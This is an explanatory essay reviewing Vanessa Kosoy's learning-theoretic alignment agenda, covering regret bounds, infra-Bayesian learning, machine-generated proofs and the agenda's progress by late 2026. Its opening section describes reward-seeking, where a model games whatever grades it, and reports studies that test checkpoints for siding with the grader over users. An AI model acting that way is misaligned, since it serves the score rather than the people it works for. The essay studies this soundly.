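A more worrying trait is reward-seeking, in which a model tries to get a high score from whatever grades it instead of doing the intended task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training makes this trait more likely, and Apollo Research's framework makes the same prediction for a fixed amount of computation. If 10,000 updates are spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced at most 1,000 times. With 1,000 environments, the maximum falls to 10. Working out what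 the grader rewards can help in every environment, so it can still be reinforced up to 10,000 times.

The evidence from real models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They taught each checkpoint that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and later checkpoints sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the blogger vigji repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

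Regret during training can't distinguish a model that aims to satisfy the grader from one that aims to do the task, because both may give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ only when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. To tell them apart, a regret bound would have to include such cases in its hypothesis class, with reward based on what the user wants.

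Theories of training address this problem more directly. Developers can check them against their own runs and change the training if a bad trait is spreading. But they predict only traits that someone has thought to measure. If a dangerous behaviour appears once in a billion responses, a sample of a million will probably miss it. These theories also don't guarantee how a model will behave in new situations, and Kosoy wants theorems for that guarantee.

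### When proofs become cheap

A guarantee for trained networks might take a very long proof, but length is becoming less of an obstacle. The Unique Games proof was one of 372 results that OpenAI released on the same day. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, includes 73 papers in theoretical computer science alone. Within the agenda itself, GPT-6 Astra improved Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound.

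When proofs took experts years, a deep theorem was some evidence that the definitions behind it were good, because people had thought them worth the effort. Kosoy uses a version of this test when she argues that a rich body of results is a sign that a theory is on the right track. Such richness is weaker evidence if a machine can produce hundreds of theorems from almost any definitions. Her other signs, such as explanatory power and practical use, are still useful.

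Choosing the right definitions therefore matters more. The Unique Games proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean could also certify that an agent has zero regret after someone has merged its whole prior into a single hypothesis, even though that result is useless. Nor can Lean check whether a human advisor ever takes a catastrophic action. Jan Betley makes a related point in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026), though he doesn't discuss proofs that are easy to produce. He argues that good science often depends on having the right concepts, and that better concepts for language models may be ones that correspond more closely to how training works.

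Machine-generated proofs should also make bad definitions easier to find. A theorist who proposes a hypothesis class could have a machine search for two members that no agent can learn together, and perhaps get an answer in a day instead of a year. In 2018 Kosoy suggested judging philosophical definitions by whether they are simple and fit intuition in cases where intuition is reliable, then trying them on new cases. Machines can speed up the last step, but people still have to judge the results.

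Proofs may also arrive before people understand them. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, complained that the Unique Games paper cited earlier work without explaining its purpose. A guarantee holds whether or not anyone understands its proof, but an unreadable proof doesn't give researchers the better concepts for thinking about AI that Kosoy also wants from theory.

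A machine might soon be able to prove a regret bound for any prior that a theorist writes down. To apply the bound to a trained network, researchers would still need evidence that the network learns as if it had that prior.

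## Which theorems pass the test, and how much of the agenda's list is done

A theorem about agents has to meet several demands at once to be much use for alignment. It should show that the agent learns, and state how fast. It should cover a broad class of environments and use an algorithm that a computer can run in a reasonable time. It should also allow for irreversible mistakes and have some connection with what people want. The table shows how six results measure up to these demands.

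| Result | Does an agent learn? | Rate | Class covered | Practical algorithm | Irreversible mistakes | Human values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI's optimality | Yes, but with no guarantee in each environment | None | All computable environments | No, uncomputable | Allowed, but not avoided | No |
| Coherence theorems | No | None | Any preferences that meet the conditions | Not applicable | Not addressed | Only their consistency |
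| Logical induction | Yes, but only beliefs | None that is useful | All efficient traders | Computable, but extremely slow | Not applicable, since it takes no actions | No |
| Delegative learning | Yes | Yes | Narrow | Only for short lists of hypotheses | Yes, with a safe advisor | Only in the 2017 version |
| Appel and Kosoy's 2025 bound | Yes | $\sqrt T$ for robust MDPs | Fairly broad, since models can leave things open | No | No, the environment restarts | No |
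| Alignment dimension | Yes | Yes | Reward classes of finite dimension | No limit on running time | Not addressed | Yes, if every label is right |

The rates column separates the first three results from the last three, which is roughly what Kosoy wants from her standard. The standard doesn't simply favour her own school, since Solomonoff's prediction theorem, which comes from the same tradition as AIXI, has both a definite error bound and a very broad class.

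Having a rate doesn't make a result practical. Hanneke and colleagues show that, leaving out constants and logarithms, a system can learn to choose good responses from about

$$\frac{k^2}{\varepsilon}\Big(d+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)$$

labelled lists of $k$ responses each. Here $d$ is the alignment dimension, $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error rate and $\delta$ is the chance that training fails. If a tenth of the responses are good and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are 1%, their theorem calls for lists of 53. For a class with dimension 19, that comes to 6.6 million lists, or about 350 million labels. A program that checks mathematical answers could supply them, but human raters probably couldn't.

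No result in the table does well in every column, and some of the gaps are permanent. A class as broad as AIXI's includes both worlds of the two-button problem, so nobody can add a regret rate to the first row without giving the agent some help. Other gaps may only reflect unfinished work. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a fast algorithm could achieve the $\sqrt T$ rate for robust MDPs. An earlier algorithm achieves it in polynomial time when the learner can see its opponent's actions, but Appel and Kosoy consider that assumption unnatural for the problems they have in mind.

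### Passing without learning much

A class with one environment is trivially learnable, and so are some much larger classes. Hanneke and colleagues describe one in which each prompt has two possible responses. The first is always good, and the second is good for some prompts and bad for others, with no pattern. The class contains infinitely many reward functions, and no finite amount of data would identify the true one. But a system can choose well without any data by picking the first response whenever it is among the candidates, and otherwise picking the second, which must be good if any candidate is.

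A system that tries to learn the reward function can do worse, because it may settle on a function that fits all its data but rates the second response as good for every new prompt. If the second response is always bad, the system can be wrong every time both responses are available. A system can choose responses well for this infinite class without any data, so the size of a class is a poor guide to how much learning a theorem guarantees.

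One way to check for such cases is to work out how well an agent could do if it ignored everything it observed. In the bandit whose arms pay 0.6 and 0.5, an agent that picks between the arms with equal probability each round loses an average of 0.05 coins per round, whichever arm is better. The UCB bound doesn't fall below that loss until about 153,000 rounds. In a shorter run, the bound alone doesn't prove that UCB will beat random choice, although in practice it usually will.

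A theorist can also make regret small by lowering the benchmark. Suppose an agent collects 5,200 coins in 10,000 rounds. It has a regret of 800 compared with an arm that pays 0.6 coins per round, but is 200 ahead of a model that guarantees only 0.5. Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge that their benchmark, the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, is easier than the best hypothesis in hindsight. They defend it on the grounds that harder benchmarks are usually unattainable in reinforcement learning. That is a good reason to use the easier one, but it makes the size of the regret less informative. The reward that the theorem guarantees, which is the benchmark minus the regret, is more useful.

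This number can be disappointing even when the regret is tiny. Suppose an AI looks for hidden clauses in contracts, and a theorem guarantees that it will do nearly as well as the best keyword search in some class. If the best search finds 60% of the clauses, the theorem guarantees only that the AI will find about 60%. The regret bound doesn't show that the class contains a good enough search, so that needs a separate argument. The guarantees in *Alignment via Generalization* similarly depend on assumptions that connect the requirements used in training to the other requirements.

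The timing of mistakes is another problem. Suppose a theorem guarantees that a system will make at most $2\sqrt T$ mistakes in its first $T$ decisions. During training, the system makes 300 mistakes in 900,000 decisions, where the theorem allows nearly 1,900. After deployment, its next 1,500 decisions could all be wrong without violating the theorem. If it had made fewer mistakes in training, the theorem would allow more after deployment. The developers can't easily use up this allowance before deployment, because they would have to find the inputs on which the system fails.

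A bound on the average is enough for some jobs but not for others. If a system's job is to test another AI for dangerous behaviour and a tenth of its tests are useless, the other tests are still useful. But if a single wrong decision could cause a catastrophe, a bound on the average doesn't protect against it.

### Useful results that the standard would reject

Logical induction has no useful convergence rate and doesn't choose actions, so it would fail a strict version of Kosoy's standard. But Appel and Kosoy cite it as one of the inspirations for the betting market in their 2025 algorithm. Their market settles bets after every round, so a bettor with a true model can reinvest its winnings. This avoids the slow learning that Kosoy criticized in logical induction, where a trader may have to wait a very long time for the proof that settles a bet.

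Suppose such a bettor starts with a two-millionth of the total wealth and gains 5% in each round in which the odds are wrong. It would own the whole market after about 300 of those rounds, so the odds can be that wrong at most about 300 times. If it started with only $2^{-100}$ of the wealth, the limit would be about 1,400. The corresponding limit in the proof for logical induction was more than $10^{31}$ mistakes. In a review that predates the 2025 paper, Kosoy said that this line of work was finally connecting logical induction and infra-Bayesianism, which she regards as two approaches to the same kind of uncertainty.

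The more lenient version of the standard, under which researchers must name the guarantee that a result will help to prove, might also have rejected logical induction in 2016, because Appel and Kosoy's guarantee relies on the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues didn't introduce until 2021. But one successful borrowing doesn't show how many similar results were never useful, and Kosoy never dismissed logical induction completely. The example gives theorists a good reason to read work that fails the standard, but only a weak reason to abandon the standard.

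Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved another result of this sort in the AIXI tradition. They showed that if some bits of a sequence follow a computable rule and the others don't, a version of Solomonoff's predictor eventually learns to predict the bits that do. In Kosoy's example, where every even-numbered bit is 0 and the agent can't compute the odd-numbered bits, this predictor would learn the zeros without using credal sets. The theorem fails two of the demands in the table because the predictor is uncomputable and takes no actions. But it addresses nonrealizability, one of the problems Kosoy considers most important, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists extending it to random patterns and to agents as a research direction.

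A standard that counted only guarantees would also exclude impossibility theorems, such as Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results. These results apply to every learning algorithm, including a trained neural network, so they cover far more systems than most regret bounds. Researchers can also use them to see which guarantees are not worth pursuing. Kosoy clearly values such theorems, since she publishes them, and a sensible version of her standard has to include them.

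### What has happened to the list

The 2023 version of the agenda names five key problems and 18 research directions, many of which have several parts. Some of the problems go back to 2018. The table shows the state of the main ones as of December 2026.

| Problem | Listed | Status | Closest result, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds the agent can't fully model | 2018 | Partly solved | Regret bounds for bandits and for environments that restart |
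| Irreversible mistakes | 2018 | Partly solved, in part by outsiders | The regret bounds need a safe advisor or mentor |
| Learning a person's values | 2018 | Open | Theorems assume a nearly infallible advisor or error-free labels |
| Harmful agents that arise inside an AI's reasoning | 2018 | Open | No theorem covers attacks through the hardware or operating system |
| Extending imprecise bandits to reinforcement learning | 2023 | Partly solved | Appel and Kosoy's bound for robust MDPs that restart |
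| A measure of difficulty for infra-Bayesian learning | 2023 | Partly solved | A coefficient that identifies learnable classes but gives loose rates |
| Computational cost of imprecise bandits | 2023 | Partly solved | A fast algorithm for a narrow class |
| A measure of difficulty for ordinary reinforcement learning | 2023 | Mostly solved by outsiders | The decision-estimation coefficient |
| Learning what the states are | 2023 | Partly solved by outsiders | Requires that random actions reach every state fairly often |
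| Password games | 2023 | Open | A proposed form for the bound, but no proof |
| Approximate planning with traps | 2023 | Open | The best achievable approximation is unknown |
| A practical universal prior | 2023 | Open | Candidate languages and preliminary results |
| Guarantees for several agents | 2023 | Open | Only two-player zero-sum games are straightforward |
| Rewards the agent can't observe | 2023 | Partly solved | A bound for cases where an experiment can reveal the reward |
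| Inferring goals from behaviour | 2023 | Open | Kosoy's uniqueness conjecture was false as stated |
| Hypotheses that don't centre on the agent | 2023 | Partly solved | A framework with a proposed repair to its main fault |

The clearest progress has been on imprecise bandits. In 2023 Kosoy proposed four ways to continue that work, and three now have partial answers. The fourth is to replace credal sets with more general infradistributions. Of the three, Kosoy and Pathak's work on computational complexity is the most complete. Their fast algorithm has the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors, because their problem includes ordinary linear bandits, where no algorithm can do better than $\sqrt T$. The hardness results explain why the class it covers is so narrow. Kosoy and Pathak leave open whether similar techniques would work in Appel and Kosoy's more general setting, and whether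 giving a learner access to some natural set of subroutines would be enough to make learning fast.

### Problems that outsiders had already worked on

Learning theorists have long had measures that determine how much data is needed to learn a class of hypotheses in simpler settings, such as the VC dimension for sorting examples into two groups. Kosoy asked for a similar measure for reinforcement learning. She later added a note to the 2023 article saying that Foster and colleagues had made significant progress on this, which she hadn't known when she wrote the article.

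Foster, Noah Golowich and Yanjun Han improved the result in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023). If the coefficient is a large enough multiple of $\varepsilon$, then every algorithm's worst-case regret is at least about

$$\frac{T\cdot\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon}{\ln T},$$

leaving out constants and a smaller term. Their upper bound also grows like $T$ times the coefficient, but with a somewhat larger $\varepsilon$ because the agent has to estimate which model is true. For a million models and a million rounds, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.001 in the lower bound and 0.0037 in the upper one. When the coefficient is proportional to $\varepsilon$, this difference changes the bound by a factor of only about four.

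Kosoy also proposed studying agents that have to work out what the states of the environment are. For example, a door that opens after three knocks looks the same after no knocks, one knock or two, so the agent needs to remember how many times it has knocked. Kosoy called such environments unifilar MDPs, then found that other researchers already knew them as regular decision processes. Alessandro Ronca and Giuseppe De Giacomo had a way to learn them, provided that random actions have a high probability of reaching every state. A 30-bit password prompt that restarts after any wrong digit fails this condition. It needs only 31 states, but random typing gets all the digits right about once in a billion attempts. Kosoy calls the condition an interesting starting point but clearly not general enough.

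Even the infra-Bayesian update rule turned out to be equivalent to one that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1993. Kosoy and Appel expressed it in different mathematical terms and combined it with reinforcement learning. These overlaps are partly a good sign, because researchers with other aims thought the same problems worth solving. They also mean that a small group can waste effort on questions others have already answered. Kosoy warned readers in 2023 that her directions on simple MDPs were especially likely to overlook known results.

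### The parts that remain open

A practical universal prior is probably the most important item still missing from the agenda, which needs hypotheses that are realistic but that an agent can learn quickly. In her later review, Kosoy described the problem as still very much open. Ali Cataltepe, whom she supervised in the MATS research programme, had found a way to account for running time in string machines, one of her candidate languages. Other MATS scholars had written an unpublished draft on compositional polytope-MDPs. Kosoy's work on ambiguous online learning also began as an attempt at this problem.

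Guarantees for several learning agents are hard to prove because each agent is part of the others' environment. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class $H$. The strategy that learns to do well against everything in $H$ may not itself be in $H$, in which case Bob's assumption is false if Alice uses it. Kosoy and Pathak say that the question of finding a natural class that avoids this problem is still open, despite recent progress with reflective oracles.

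Infra-Bayesian agents have an easier time in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each can treat the other as an adversary, and if they can randomize and have suitable hypotheses, they converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Games where cooperation pays are harder, as the repeated prisoner's dilemma illustrates. Suppose that in each round both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player can always defect, or play tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Over 100 rounds, the totals are:

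| Strategy | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 100 | 104 |
| Tit-for-tat | 99 | 300 |

Everyone always defecting is a Nash equilibrium, because nobody can gain by switching. But against a constant defector, tit-for-tat scores only one point less than defecting. If players usually choose the better strategy but sometimes choose one that is slightly worse, some will play tit-for-tat. Once more than about 0.5% of opponents do so, it becomes the better choice. Kosoy conjectures that in long repeated games, such players approach outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. She had no proof in 2023. By the time of her review, she thought the most promising direction for groups of agents was infra-Bayesian haggling, an approach by another MATS scholar, Hanna Gabor.

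Kosoy objects to hypotheses that centre on the agent because of what they treat as simple. AIXI favours hypotheses that give a short description of its own observations. Physicists prefer short equations for particles and fields, and would find the same laws much more complicated if they had to express them as the colours that reach a particular person's retina. Her alternative, infra-Bayesian physicalism, describes the universe by the computations it runs. In the framework's original form, an agent couldn't assign a negative value to running a computation. Kosoy called this by far the biggest problem with the framework, and has since outlined a solution in a short post.

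Most of the progress has therefore been on the statistics of learning, where researchers can choose a simple class and prove a bound. They have made slower progress on finding a class that resembles the real world and connecting the bounds with human values. This partly reflects Kosoy's plan, which begins with the theory of agents and leaves most work on alignment methods until later. But success on the simpler problems is limited evidence that the same approach will solve the harder ones.

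### Publications and funding

Learning theorists outside alignment have accepted the work as a contribution to their field. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published Kosoy's 75-page paper on imprecise bandits in 2025. The Conference on Learning Theory, one of the field's main venues, accepted Appel and Kosoy's paper in 2025 and Kosoy's paper on ambiguous online learning in 2026. These acceptances are decent evidence that the mathematics is sound and interesting, but weaker evidence that the results matter for alignment. The abstracts of the bandit paper and Appel and Kosoy's paper don't mention alignment.

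A few people outside Kosoy's laboratory, CORAL, have also started to build on the theory. Aryal and colleagues, a team of 15 in the SPAR mentoring programme, describe their infra-Bayesian agent in a paper accepted for a workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference. They say that comparatively little work has turned the theory's mathematical objects into concrete agents.

Funders have supported the agenda on a small scale. Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper acknowledges funding from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), among others. Kosoy and Pathak's October 2026 paper acknowledges ARIA and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. In an undated request on the funding site Manifund, Kosoy said that she and Appel had spent about \$400,000 in the previous year. She asked for enough to cover a third researcher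 for about a year, but raised nothing. That isn't strong evidence against the agenda, since donors on one website may have had many reasons for not funding it. Vinayak Pathak lists CORAL as his affiliation, so it had at least one researcher besides Kosoy and Appel by October 2026.

ALTER, the nonprofit where Kosoy directs AI research, had also announced a prize for work on the agenda, and she hoped her 2023 article would help people who wanted to compete. She doesn't mention a winner in her later review, and she attributes the new results to herself, her collaborators and scholars she had mentored.

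### Kosoy's own estimates

In April 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution to alignment, but much less sure that it would do so in time. She thought progress had been pretty good for the hours people had put in and saw no obstacle that cast doubt on the whole effort, but she said most of the work was still ahead. In her later review, she wrote that the agenda had more problems ready to work on than researchers, so a shortage of capable people still limited it.

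The record since 2023 supports her view of productivity. In less than four years, a group of two or three people has made progress on three of the four proposed extensions of imprecise bandits. The record gives less support to the hope of finishing soon, because her plan leaves most of the work on a specific alignment method until all five key problems have fairly good solutions, and none has one yet.

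Readers who reviewed the 2023 article disagreed about what AI researchers might change. One thought people who plan to automate alignment research seldom consider what the automated researchers should work on, and suggested Kosoy's problems. Another found the agenda aesthetically appealing but thought safety research based on AIXI was overrated compared with agendas that rely on automation. GPT-6 Astra's improvement to Kosoy and Pathak's bound is an early example of what the first reader suggested, though the work started from months of notes and a problem definition that people had already chosen.
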